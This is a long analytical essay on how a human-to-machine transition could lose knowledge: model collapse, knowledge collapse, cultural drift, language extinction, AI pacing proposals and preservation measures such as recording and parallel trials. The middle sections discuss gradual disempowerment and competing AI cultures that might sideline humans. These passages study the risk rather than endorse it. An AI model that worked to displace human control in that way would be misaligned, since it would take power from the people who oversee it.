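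When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare cases disappear long before the output turns to nonsense. Suppose a model has learned 100 bread recipes, one of which includes a two-day wait, and writes 100 new recipes, each with a 1% chance of including the wait. There is a 37% chance that none of the new recipes includes it. For a step that appears in 10% of the recipes, the chance is about one in 38,000. If the next model learns only from the new recipes, it can't recover a step that none of them contains. Genetic drift removes rare gene variants from small populations in the same way.

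Models can make the problem worse than chance alone would. *Future of AI Models* (2025) explains that synthetic samples tend to contain too many of the most likely values and too few unlikely ones. So each generation shifts a little further towards what is already common. Average quality may look fine for some time, since most users ask about common things.

Pure replacement of human data by machine output does eventually ruin a model. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves this for a simple case in which the original data follow a bell curve in several dimensions. After *T* generations, the expected gap between the model and the original is at least

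1 − exp(−*T*²*d* / (128π*n*))

where *d* is the effective number of dimensions and *n* is the smallest sample that any generation learns from. The gap is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the original give to any event. With 100 dimensions and samples of 1,000, it is at least 2.5% after ten generations, 9.5% after 20 and 92% after 100. At first, doubling the number of generations makes this minimum about four times as large, because each model inherits earlier errors and then adds to them.

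### Keeping real data in the mix

Hardly anyone needs to train models like this, because human data remain when machines add to them. Shumailov and colleagues found that the damage was minor if each generation was also trained on 10% of the original data. In the bread example, if ten of every 100 recipes came from the original collection, a lost step would have about a 10% chance of reappearing in each generation.

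In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a simple statistical model to compare replacing data in each generation with accumulating them. Replacement adds the same amount of error every generation, so the error after 20 generations is 20 times the error after one. If each new batch is added to all the earlier ones, the second generation adds only a quarter as much error as the first, the third a ninth, and so on. Because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow.

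More recent work mostly agrees. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models learn only from synthetic data, but reports a proof that a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable. According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference. These claims are compatible, since a little real data may prevent complete collapse while a larger share is needed to keep quality high.

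One problem with accumulation is that a fixed stock of human data becomes a shrinking share of the total. *ForTIFAI* (2025) tests models as the share of real data falls from 100% to 15% over six stages, and counts the rounds of synthetic training before performance drops below a set level. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) considers another realistic case, in which models learn from one another's output as well as from real data.

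Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. *Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers have used eight definitions. Under the strictest, any increase in error compared with training on real data counts as collapse, so Gerstgrasser's models would have collapsed even though their error stopped growing. The definition relevant to lost information requires only that rare cases become under-represented. A model could collapse in this sense while improving at almost everything else.

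Models have become much better even though the web now contains a great deal of machine-written text, so the general decline that many people feared in 2024 has not happened. Dhar's Science News article, *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs may be a bad idea*, reports that Shumailov himself thought ordinary users were unlikely to notice any collapse, because AI companies check their data carefully. People who build smaller models have more to worry about. Companies' checks are also likely to miss a rare farming practice unless somebody has included it in the tests.

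Minority cultures are more exposed. *Position* (2026), a paper on model collapse and communities with little data, explains that synthetic text can easily swamp a small body of real writing. If a language has 1,000 documents online and machines add 9,000, human writing falls to a tenth of the total. Adding 9,000 documents to English would make no noticeable difference. Dialects and minority viewpoints are often already rare in the data, and collecting more from these groups is expensive. Synthetic text has already swamped some smaller Wikipedias. In 2025 Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, asked for it to be closed because people who didn't speak the language had filled it with poor articles, many of them machine translations.

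The remedy for model collapse is mainly to save and label human data, which takes fairly little effort. It could work in a fast transition as well as in a slow one if somebody saved the data early. But saved data can't supply what people never recorded or what they would have gone on to discover.

### Knowledge collapse

The way people use AI could narrow what a society knows even if the models themselves did not degrade. Andrew Peterson called this "knowledge collapse" in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024). In his simulation, people learn either from the full range of knowledge or from an AI source that leaves out the rarest parts, and what they learn becomes public knowledge. When the AI source was 20% cheaper, public beliefs ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when there was no discount.

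That figure depends on Peterson's assumptions, especially that the AI leaves out rare knowledge and that people are slow to realise what that knowledge is worth. If they realise this quickly, they go back to the more expensive sources and the damage is smaller. Slow feedback is a problem here too, because a cook who never hears about an old way of preparing food may not find out that anything is missing.

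Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar described a different mechanism in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that the community shares and knowledge of one's own situation. A farmer who works out what to plant in her field also learns something about farming in general, and some of this reaches her neighbours. If an AI tells her what to plant, she gets a good answer without the effort, but her neighbours learn nothing from her.

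When the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily stop making an effort, the community's general knowledge can eventually fall to nothing. People may then be worse off than with a less accurate AI. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that general knowledge comes only from human effort. Machines can discover general truths too, as AlphaFold did when it learned to predict the shapes of proteins better than any scientist could. The farmer's AI might also collect results from thousands of fields and learn much more than her neighbours would have. The model is more convincing where machines cannot observe the results, or where a company keeps what its AI learns to itself.

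### Whether ideas and styles are narrowing

Experiments have found that using AI can make writing somewhat less varied. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people write very short stories, and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4 first. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative and better written, and the least creative writers gained most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the AI, even though the stories written with its ideas were more like one another.

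A small study by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He suggests that the type of model matters. They had 38 people write essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with a version OpenAI had adjusted using human feedback. Only the adjusted version made the essays more alike, and the similarity came from the model's text. What people wrote themselves was no less varied. Training a model to give answers that most people like may therefore cause much of the narrowing, in which case companies could reduce it.

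Using several companies' models doesn't necessarily add variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers described time as a river, and most of the rest described it as a weaver. Human writers also overuse the river, but 1,250 people would probably have come up with more than two main ideas.

Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite when they asked more than 800 people in over 40 countries to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. Each person first saw ideas from earlier participants, in some cases mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Groups that saw many AI ideas produced a more varied collection than groups that saw none, although the individual ideas were no more creative. Perhaps people react to a list of AI suggestions by thinking of something different, whereas a writer who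 needs a plot is more likely to use the one the AI suggests. All these experiments used models that are now old, and none lasted long enough to show whether people's own ideas would change.

Brinkmann and colleagues describe research in which a program rated the decisions of professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions hardly improved until AlphaGo's victory in 2016, then improved quickly. Some of the improvement came from copying the machine, but players also began to make moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. Players soon found out whether a new move worked, which people can rarely do with a new custom.

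## How a slow transition can lose information too

A slow transition gives people more time to pass on what they know, but some of that knowledge disappears in the meantime for reasons unrelated to machines. Old people die without having taught anyone, and children grow up speaking a different language from their grandparents. If this loss is fast enough, a civilisation that waits 50 years may have less to hand over to its machines than one that goes ahead at once. Hanson thinks the shared norms of modern culture are already getting worse, and that machines may offer the best hope of reversing this.

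### Hanson's cultural drift

Hanson's argument concerns norms, status and other shared features of a culture that one person can't easily change alone. Someone who rejects her neighbours' views on marriage, for example, will probably suffer for it even if her own views would work better. Hanson compares these features to the ones that define a biological species, and he thinks selection can improve them only by favouring some whole cultures over others.

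Selection can keep cultures adaptive only if there are many different cultures, enough hardship to eliminate the ones that fail, and fairly slow change. Hanson thinks the world met all these conditions three centuries ago and no longer does, so he compares it to a speeding car that is hard to steer. In *Our Big Oops* he also blames people's admiration for activists who push for big cultural changes mostly for reasons unrelated to whether those changes are adaptive.

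Hanson concludes that norms have probably been moving away from what works. He thinks some of this movement is random and some is predictable, because people are returning to the habits of their forager ancestors, with more leisure and travel and less work, religion and self-control. They are also having fewer children, which he considers the clearest sign of trouble.

Finally, Hanson expects innovation almost to stop once the population shrinks, because fewer people should produce fewer new ideas. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* he estimates that the progress still to come equals a little over half a century's worth at past rates. Meanwhile, insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) double about every 20 years. At that rate, 400,000 people, roughly the number of Amish today, would become 400 million in 200 years. Hanson expects such groups eventually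 to replace today's civilisation, as Christians took over the Roman Empire, and to discard much of what today's civilisation values.

Steady doubling over two centuries is a big assumption. A commenter on the forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* pointed out that the Amish may change as they grow and that liberal branches may split off.

If Hanson is right, norms lose adaptive information with every decade of waiting, and a civilisation that waits too long may lose the ability to build the machines at all. Losing that ability looks unlikely now that AI is improving so quickly. The loss of information is a danger only if norms really are getting worse.

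### Drift, parasites and the word "adaptive"

Tyler agrees that modern norms are bad for human genes but thinks Hanson has the wrong cause. In *The problem with Robin Hanson's cultural drift* (2025), he asks why science, mathematics, technology and language have not gone wrong too if the cause is too many undirected changes. His answer is that memes and genes benefit from the same changes in those fields but compete over values. Biologists use "drift" for change without selection, but Tyler thinks selection on norms is strong and favours memes that spread while reducing their hosts' fertility. He called drift "a sideshow" in an earlier post, *The demographic transition revisited* (2024).

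Hanson has a good answer about science and technology, because he exempts anything that individuals can try out and quickly judge. Language is a better example for Tyler, since nobody can change it alone. But speakers find out at once when others misunderstand them, while people get no such warning about a bad way to bring up children. We could decide between the two accounts by looking at which norms have spread. If Tyler is right, most of them should help to spread themselves, for example by keeping people in education or sending them into teaching and the media. If Hanson is right, many should lack this advantage.

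What machines could do about the problem depends on which account is right. Stronger competition between cultures might correct the drift Hanson describes. In Tyler's account, machines give memes a second host, which would leave human genes even worse off.

Several of Hanson's readers object that he keeps changing what he means by "adaptive". A commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* distinguishes three measures: how well a culture spreads, how many children its members have, and how much profit an AI earns for its owner. A company that demands long hours might spread its culture and profit its owner even if its employees have few children. Another commenter, on *AI is Acceleration*, argues that if "adaptive" means lasting into the future, peasant cultures were not adaptive, because modern culture replaced them.

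The second objection is weak, since something can suit its surroundings very well and still lose out when they change. The first is mostly fair. When a peasant culture usually spread by feeding more children than its neighbours did, the different meanings of "adaptive" coincided, and Hanson could use one word for all of them. They no longer coincide, so anyone who wants to make culture "adaptive" again has to say which kind of success they want.

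The forum post also argues that if the Amish replace modern liberal culture, selection between cultures is working as Hanson thinks it should, so it is unclear who has lost anything. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture, and that Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. He added that because modern liberal culture is global, its collapse would do damage almost everywhere. This is a sensible answer, but it shifts the worry to losing things that people value, which stronger selection could also eliminate.

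### Competing machine cultures

Hanson became more hopeful when he considered AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he wrote that many people object to letting markets control more of human life but seem to mind less about letting markets control AIs. Competition among AIs could then be strong enough to end the drift.

*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that cultural selection would be much stronger among digital minds. Companies could make them faster than the economy grew, so wages would fall until they barely covered the minds' running costs, and groups with bad norms would fail as peasant communities once did. The effect on variety is less clear, because cheap communication pushes everyone towards one culture but different groups might handle the change to machines differently. Hanson sees no reason to expect less internal drift if the machines inherit people's admiration for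 cultural activists. Their economy might also double every few months, so selection would have to keep up with much faster change.

Hanson thinks people could block this remedy if they love AIs so much that they give them rights that protect them from competition. He would like people to see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic", because too much fear could also block it. Fearful people may pass laws that tie AIs to human culture, which would stop AIs from developing better-adapted cultures of their own. Hanson considers this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

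In another post, *Finish The Industrial Revolution, Or Bust*, Hanson asks why an AI culture modelled on human culture would avoid the same breakdown, and he recommends letting markets run more of education, medicine, law and government, whether or not AI arrives. His analysis of digital minds only partly answers that question, because it makes a good case for stronger selection but not for greater variety. Existing models do not look promising on variety, since models from different companies tend to give the same few metaphors for time.

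*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) adds another reason for doubt. It simulates groups of people who learn from one another and use AI to different degrees. In the simulations, competition between groups can favour a way of using AI that lets culture keep accumulating, but only when the groups stay well separated and light use of AI does little to reduce the variety of what people produce. Hanson thinks the world has lost such well-separated groups.

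Even if the remedy worked, it would mainly create new information. Competing machine cultures would find norms that help machines succeed, and some old human rules for trade or settling disputes might survive among them, but they would have no reason to find or keep good norms for raising human children. As the commenter on *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* put it, the obvious adaptation for AI cultures would be to cut people out altogether. Hanson's argument is therefore a much stronger reason for speed if the goal is a civilisation with working norms, whoever lives in it, than if the goal is to keep what humans have already learned.

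### How fast languages are disappearing

Languages are a good test of how quickly background loss happens, because linguists keep lists of them. The best-known figure is that one language dies every two weeks. Boissonneault and Hammarström (2026), in *What do we know about the language extinction rate?*, traced it to a 1992 essay by the linguist Michael Krauss. In the regions he and his colleagues knew, children were no longer learning 624 of 1,252 languages. Data for the whole world suggested a share of no more than about 20%, but Krauss settled on half after two other linguists independently guessed that share. He projected that 3,000 languages would die out in the coming century. In 2000 David Crystal calculated that this would mean one every two weeks, and others repeated his illustration as if it were a measurement.

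*Ethnologue* listed 7,159 living languages in 2025 and classed about 16% of them as no longer passed on to children. UNESCO's 2010 atlas suggests about 24%. Researchers who count actual disappearances estimate that four to nine languages die out each year, or 0.06–0.13% of the total. Boissonneault and Hammarström think this method probably underestimates the rate, but even losing one language every two weeks would mean losing less than 0.4% a year.

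A language counts as living until its last speaker dies, but much of what its speakers know may have stopped reaching children decades earlier. In *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021) analysed 6,511 languages and projected that more than 1,500 could disappear by the end of the century unless people intervene. According to *The Scientific and Cultural Cost of Convenience Sampling*, they also projected that an average of 72 languages a year, about 1% of all living languages, would lose their last child speakers.

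This looks high compared with the recent record. *Ethnologue*'s count of languages that children no longer learn fell slightly, from 1,192 in 2014 to 1,164 in 2025, mainly because some of those languages lost their last speakers. At 72 a year, nearly 800 languages would have joined the list over that period. But many more languages are now learned by only some of the children in their communities, so the pace could increase.

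Bromham and colleagues found that languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent longer at school. Contact with neighbouring languages did no harm in itself. Roads and schools will keep spreading at any pace of transition, so a slower one would not stop the loss of languages.

*The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) estimates how much useful knowledge, rather than how many languages, the Amazon could lose. It collects published reports of how people there use native plants, and 74% of the uses were known from only one culture. If every threatened Indigenous language disappeared by 2100, along with its speakers' plant knowledge, the region's total would shrink by 26%, or about 0.4% a year. If the reports that do not name a language also came from threatened ones, the loss would be 61%, or a little over 1%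 a year.

These are worst cases, because people who change languages can keep their remedies. The reports are also already in print, so mainly the living practice would disappear. But knowledge held by the half of Amazonian Indigenous groups that do not appear in this literature could disappear without a record.

### What waiting costs

Nobody has measured the rate of background loss for human know-how as a whole, but 1% a year is a reasonable illustration for its more vulnerable parts. At that rate, if people record nothing, 82% remains after 20 years (0.99²⁰) and 61% after 50 (0.99⁵⁰).

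Suppose machines that took over today would take in 70% of this knowledge. After a 20-year delay, they would have to take in 86% of what was left to end up with the same amount. After 50 years, even a perfect transfer would leave them with less. This comparison favours a fast transition because it assumes that the takeover itself would stop the background loss and leaves out whatever people learn while they wait.

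Recording considerably reduces the loss. Suppose people record 3% of the remaining unrecorded knowledge each year, while another 1% disappears. After 50 years, they have recorded 65% of the original stock in a form that machines can use, 13% is still known but unrecorded, and 22% has been lost during the wait.

AI can help with the recording. Ikema is a language of Okinawa in Japan with about 1,300 speakers, most over 60. Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*, trained a speech-recognition system on field recordings of Ikema and found that the system could greatly reduce transcription time. *Oral to Web* (2026) documented 14 endangered languages of Bangladesh, and even the ones closest to extinction yielded enough material for linguists to analyse. A pause in AI that also held back tools like speech recognition would waste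 some of the extra time it gave for recording.

### Losing influence one step at a time

A slow transition could also remove people from their own culture without their noticing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People influence these systems by voting, buying and striking. But the systems serve people mostly because firms need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers. When machines can fill these roles more cheaply, that reason disappears. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

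The argument about culture starts from the fact that customs and ideas have always needed human hosts. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they helped the communities that had them. Harmful ones could do only limited damage, because a community they ruined could no longer pass them on. Hanson relies on much the same mechanism but thinks it has already failed. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to fail when machines can carry culture without people. An ideology that called for human extinction could then spread without living humans. Hanson hopes for freely evolving machine cultures, which are close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

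Each step towards that point is attractive for ordinary reasons. An AI companion has endless patience, and AI can cheaply make songs and stories to suit one listener. As more people use them, anyone who refuses misses more of what their friends talk about. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible result with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, although their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live. Human culture could flourish in the same way while machines decided where culture as a whole was going, and counting human novels and concerts would not reveal the loss of influence.

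People might not object even if they did notice. Sahoo points out that culture shapes the values people use to judge governments and markets, so a change in culture can also change what alarms them. Competition also makes the transition harder to stop. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth.

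Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with power, but one mechanism they describe could also lose information. They expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think machines will soon take over. A slow, predictable transition gives people plenty of notice. A student who expects machines to perform all surgery in 20 years has little reason to spend 15 years learning it. Surgery could then run short of trainees long before the machines were ready, and many expert surgeons would have retired by the time engineers needed to learn from them. In a sudden transition, more of them would still be working.

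### Replies to gradual disempowerment

The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people would keep control of culture because they would be its customers. Even if nobody earned wages, some humans would still own companies and land, and AIs could invest on their behalf. Whoever made culture would have to please these owners. If AI exploited some people, they would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were flourishing. The post also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond, with help from AI. It accepts that wealth and power might end up with very few people, but doubts that everyone would lose them unless the AIs had goals that conflicted with their owners' interests.

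Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these scenarios society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Every feedback in them makes things worse, whereas people have historically also organised, fought back and changed direction. How people respond depends on what they expect, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Fear of advanced AI could therefore cause a major upheaval before the AI itself does, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

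These replies seriously weaken the claim that humans would lose power without a struggle, but they do less to show that useful information would survive. Human customers were in charge in 1930, and most American silent films still disappeared because those customers preferred sound. People can organise to defend jobs that they see disappearing, but hardly anyone would campaign to keep a practice whose benefit they can't see, such as waiting two days before baking manioc bread.

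### When extra time helps

Extra time helps most when the old practice continues alongside the new one and people use the overlap to record the old practice or test the machines against it. If a pottery company has stopped training potters and nobody records what the remaining ones do, an extra ten years won't preserve their knowledge after they retire.

The amount of information lost during a slow transition also depends on how it is stored. A 50-year delay puts hardly any genome sequences or printed books at risk if they exist in many copies, but knowledge that only a few elderly people hold will not last that long. Most speakers of Ikema are over 60, so linguists have perhaps 20 years to record the majority of them, regardless of when machines take over.

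## What follows for the choice of pace

A longer overlap between people and machines would save some of what people know, if they used the time to teach, record and test it. This is a reason to slow the transition only if somebody can slow it and the delay would not postpone too many benefits. Even then, another measure with fewer drawbacks might save the same information.

### Whether anyone can set the pace

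Tyler thought that technology drives history along a largely fixed course, so people could do little to slow the machines. In February 2014 he wrote that chance also plays a part, and that his view would fail if a single agent took over the whole evolutionary process and held growth back for a long time. Like many people, he disliked the idea of such a world monopoly. A second objection to slowing down is therefore that a power strong enough to hold back technology everywhere might do more damage than a fast transition.

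Weaker kinds of control have sometimes worked. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers held off until scientists agreed on safety principles at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. That pause lasted less than a year and involved few laboratories and little money. Laws can hold back a technology for much longer where competition is local. New Jersey banned self-service petrol stations in 1949 and kept the ban for more than 70 years, and its stations faced no foreign competition. A pottery company that keeps its potters, however, can be undercut by cheaper pots from abroad.

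Companies developing advanced AI are in much the same position as the pottery company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would be safer if all the companies slowed down, but any company that slows down alone falls behind. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of these companies signed a letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and political tools to pace AI development deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Anthropic thinks a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could prove they had slowed down.

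Tyler's alternative was to speed up humans and their companion animals. He expected this to keep them useful for longer, but not to let them keep up with the machines. That would help preserve some information, because a company that still needs a potter pays her to keep practising and has a reason to train her successor. But it might not gain much time. Fist, Khan and colleagues report in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI capabilities in software development double every seven months. If people somehow became twice as capable on the same scale, the machines would catch up in another seven months.

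People who learn faster would not necessarily keep more of what they know, either, because learning new techniques twice as quickly gives them no extra reason to hold on to the old ones. Faster learning also would not let parents find out any sooner how their children will turn out. Tyler's advice would therefore help most with skills that employers still want and very little with customs and norms.

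### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, his reasons were security and alignment (getting AI systems to behave in line with human values and intentions). The loss of cultural information was not among them, but the case shows how much time one company can gain by acting alone.

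Amodei called six weeks substantial because, by his account, American developers are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead China by more than six months to a year. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors did not obviously punish the company, although other news may have moved the price.

The gain looks much smaller when measured by AI capabilities. The day after the announcement, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He reported that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was a slight underestimate. Much of the difference presumably arises because Anthropic's other research continues while the big training run is delayed.

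Lifland expected more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new AI model to help build better ones. Amodei suggested a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. If that applied to every improvement from January 2027, then in Lifland's model the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These are median estimates and are very uncertain.

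A five-month delay would add little time for passing on a craft. In the invented example of a race between transfer and abandonment, where items wait an average of ten years for transfer, a five-year transition saves 33% of them, and adding five months raises this to 35%. A delay of many years would make a real difference, and some people want one. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Lifland thinks a slowdown of that kind would probably require an agreement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants AI development to go more slowly, but considers stopping or pausing it neither feasible nor desirable.

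These proposals also slow a different process from the one Tyler worried about. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers create AIs above a given level of capability. But a potter loses her job when her employer buys a machine, and that machine may have been on the market for years. Fist and colleagues want any slowdown to leave the spread of existing AI alone, and ideally to speed it up. That makes sense if the main danger is a model that nobody can control, but it could shorten the overlap in workshops and kitchens even as the most advanced research slowed down.

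Adoption is also the part of the transition that people can most easily control locally. A hospital can require its surgeons to keep operating, and a town can keep its water council, without waiting for a treaty. Institutions that serve people nearby have more freedom to do this than exporters do.

### When waiting is worth something

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area when the damage would be permanent and the area's value was uncertain. They showed that keeping the area has an extra value, called quasi-option value, if people can expect to learn more before they have to decide. This value comes entirely from being able to act on what one learns, so it does not depend on disliking risk.

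Suppose the residents of a valley are considering replacing their council of farmers with software that shares out the water. The software would bring benefits worth 10 in the first year and a total of 50 in later years. But there is a 30% chance that the council knows something important that the software lacks, in which case losing the council would eventually cause a loss of 150. Replacing it now is worth 60 − 0.3 × 150 = 15 on average. If the only alternative is never to replace it, which is worth 0, the residents should replace it now.

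Suppose a one-year study would settle the question. The valley could then give up the first year's benefits and install the software only if the council turned out to be dispensable. This plan would be worth 0.7 × 50 = 35. Waiting a year without learning anything would be worth only 50 − 45 = 5. The difference, 30, is the quasi-option value, and it is well above the 10 that the valley loses by waiting.

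The result changes if the loss is reversible. If the farmers could rebuild the council for 20 and recover everything it knew, they could install the software now and switch back after the study if necessary. This plan is worth 10 + 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 20 = 39, which is better than waiting.

It also changes if the valley learns very little in a year. Suppose only a severe drought would reveal what the council knows, and such a drought has a one in 30 chance of happening in any year. Waiting a year is then worth about 6, much less than going ahead. If each year of delay loses another 10 in benefits, the valley should not wait more than three years, even for an answer it is certain to get.

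A fast transition is most dangerous for practices whose value shows slowly or rarely, but a short delay teaches people least about those practices, which is a problem for Tyler's argument. The valley would do better to look for a faster way to learn, such as going through the council's records of past droughts or asking its oldest members to work through an imaginary drought alongside the software.

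### What delay costs

Some people may die because of a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If machines could eventually prevent 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 620,000 more deaths.

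Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient can wait in the hope of a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, they stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for another 1,400 years on average, but there is a chance *x* that it kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

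(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If successful AI gave people only 20 extra years, the same calculation would justify a risk of at most a third.

Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research progresses. The best delay is usually between zero and nine years. It is longest when research progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes waiting unnecessary, while with very slow progress waiting achieves little. In many cases, he recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. That pause could also help preserve information, since very capable machines could help record it, but it would be too short to train many apprentices.

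The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that this is an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom acknowledges in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he counted only the interests of people alive today and that a full answer would have to weigh other important factors. Leaving out future people matters for lost information because most of those who might one day need a forgotten practice have not been born.

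His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), does count future people. It argues that advanced technology could let a very large number of people live happily in space, so every year of delay prevents a huge number of good lives. But Bostrom concludes that utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of those possible lives. By his estimate, reducing the risk of permanent disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

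On that view, a loss of information could justify a long delay if it permanently damaged the future. Forgetting how to keep powerful groups from fighting might cause such damage if the machines could not work it out again in time, but forgetting a way of making bread would not, because later cooks could invent other good ones. Counting future people therefore strongly supports protecting a few kinds of information, but gives little support to slowing everything down to protect the rest.

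Even someone who cared only about saving information would not want to wait forever, because some is lost each year anyway. Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting stops being worthwhile when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background risk. We can apply the same rule to know-how. Suppose 1% of it disappears each year, and machines taking over today would take in 70% of what is left. If recording raises that share by two percentage points a year, the proportional gain is almost 3%, so waiting saves more than it loses. Once the share reaches 95% and rises by only half a point a year, the gain is smaller than the 1% loss, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. This rule ignores the life-saving and other benefits that delay postpones, so it gives the longest wait that preserving information alone could justify.

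### Measures that do the work of slowness

Filming a craft before a company automates it is probably the cheapest measure. A good recording can preserve anything people can see or describe, such as the order of the steps, the timing and the quantities. It is less good at preserving how a material feels, and it can miss details that nobody has noticed.

In the 2000s, American nuclear engineers tried to make Fogbank, a secret material they needed for refurbishing old warheads. Production had stopped years before, and few people who knew the process were left. The engineers followed the old records, but the material did not come out right. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that modern purification removed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so interviewing them would not have helped either. For the same reason, somebody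 who films a potter should also keep samples of her clay and glazes.

Continuing to train people preserves the skill itself, including the parts nobody can explain. For example, carpenters rebuild the main buildings of the Ise shrine in Japan about every 20 years, so people who worked on one rebuilding as apprentices can lead the next. Training also keeps a skill ready for emergencies. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation.

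Such programmes cost much more than recordings, especially for hard skills, which may need hundreds of learners according to Henrich's model. They can also preserve only a simplified version of the skill. A trainee surgeon who practises only to provide a backup will see fewer unusual patients than one who operates every day. Somebody also has to choose which skills to support, so the programmes can't protect a practice if nobody suspects it is valuable.

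Running the old and new methods side by side is better at finding such surprises. In the 1980s many American weather stations replaced their glass thermometers with electronic ones, mostly without using both for a time. The new instruments gave slightly lower daily maximums and slightly higher minimums. Climatologists had to estimate the difference afterwards by comparing these stations with neighbours that still used the old thermometers. With an overlap at each station, they could have measured it directly.

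A side-by-side trial can reveal what the old method did even if its users could not explain it, but only if somebody measures the right thing for long enough. A food company that compared manioc bread made with and without the two-day wait might test only the taste. The trial can also be expensive, since the company pays for everything twice. It would cost much less to keep the old method in a small sample of workplaces. A company with 50 workshops could leave two unautomated, and these would still show where the machines went wrong, although they would not preserve every local technique.

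Some information is too spread out for any of these measures. A rule for settling disputes may work only because people know one another, share a religion and expect to stay in the same place. Protecting communities that live differently keeps all these parts working together, whether or not an outsider understands them. Each local Amish congregation, for example, decides which technologies to accept, so one may allow something that another forbids, and outsiders can compare the results. Living populations also carry gene variants whose effects nobody can yet work out from a sequence in a database.

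This protection has moral limits, because people in such communities have no duty to preserve knowledge for everyone else. Many will want phones, hospitals or jobs elsewhere, and it would be wrong to keep them from leaving. A government can protect their land, their schools and their right to refuse a technology, but their children may still choose another life. These communities also cannot preserve skills that depend on a large industrial economy, such as surgery, for which the Amish go to ordinary hospitals.

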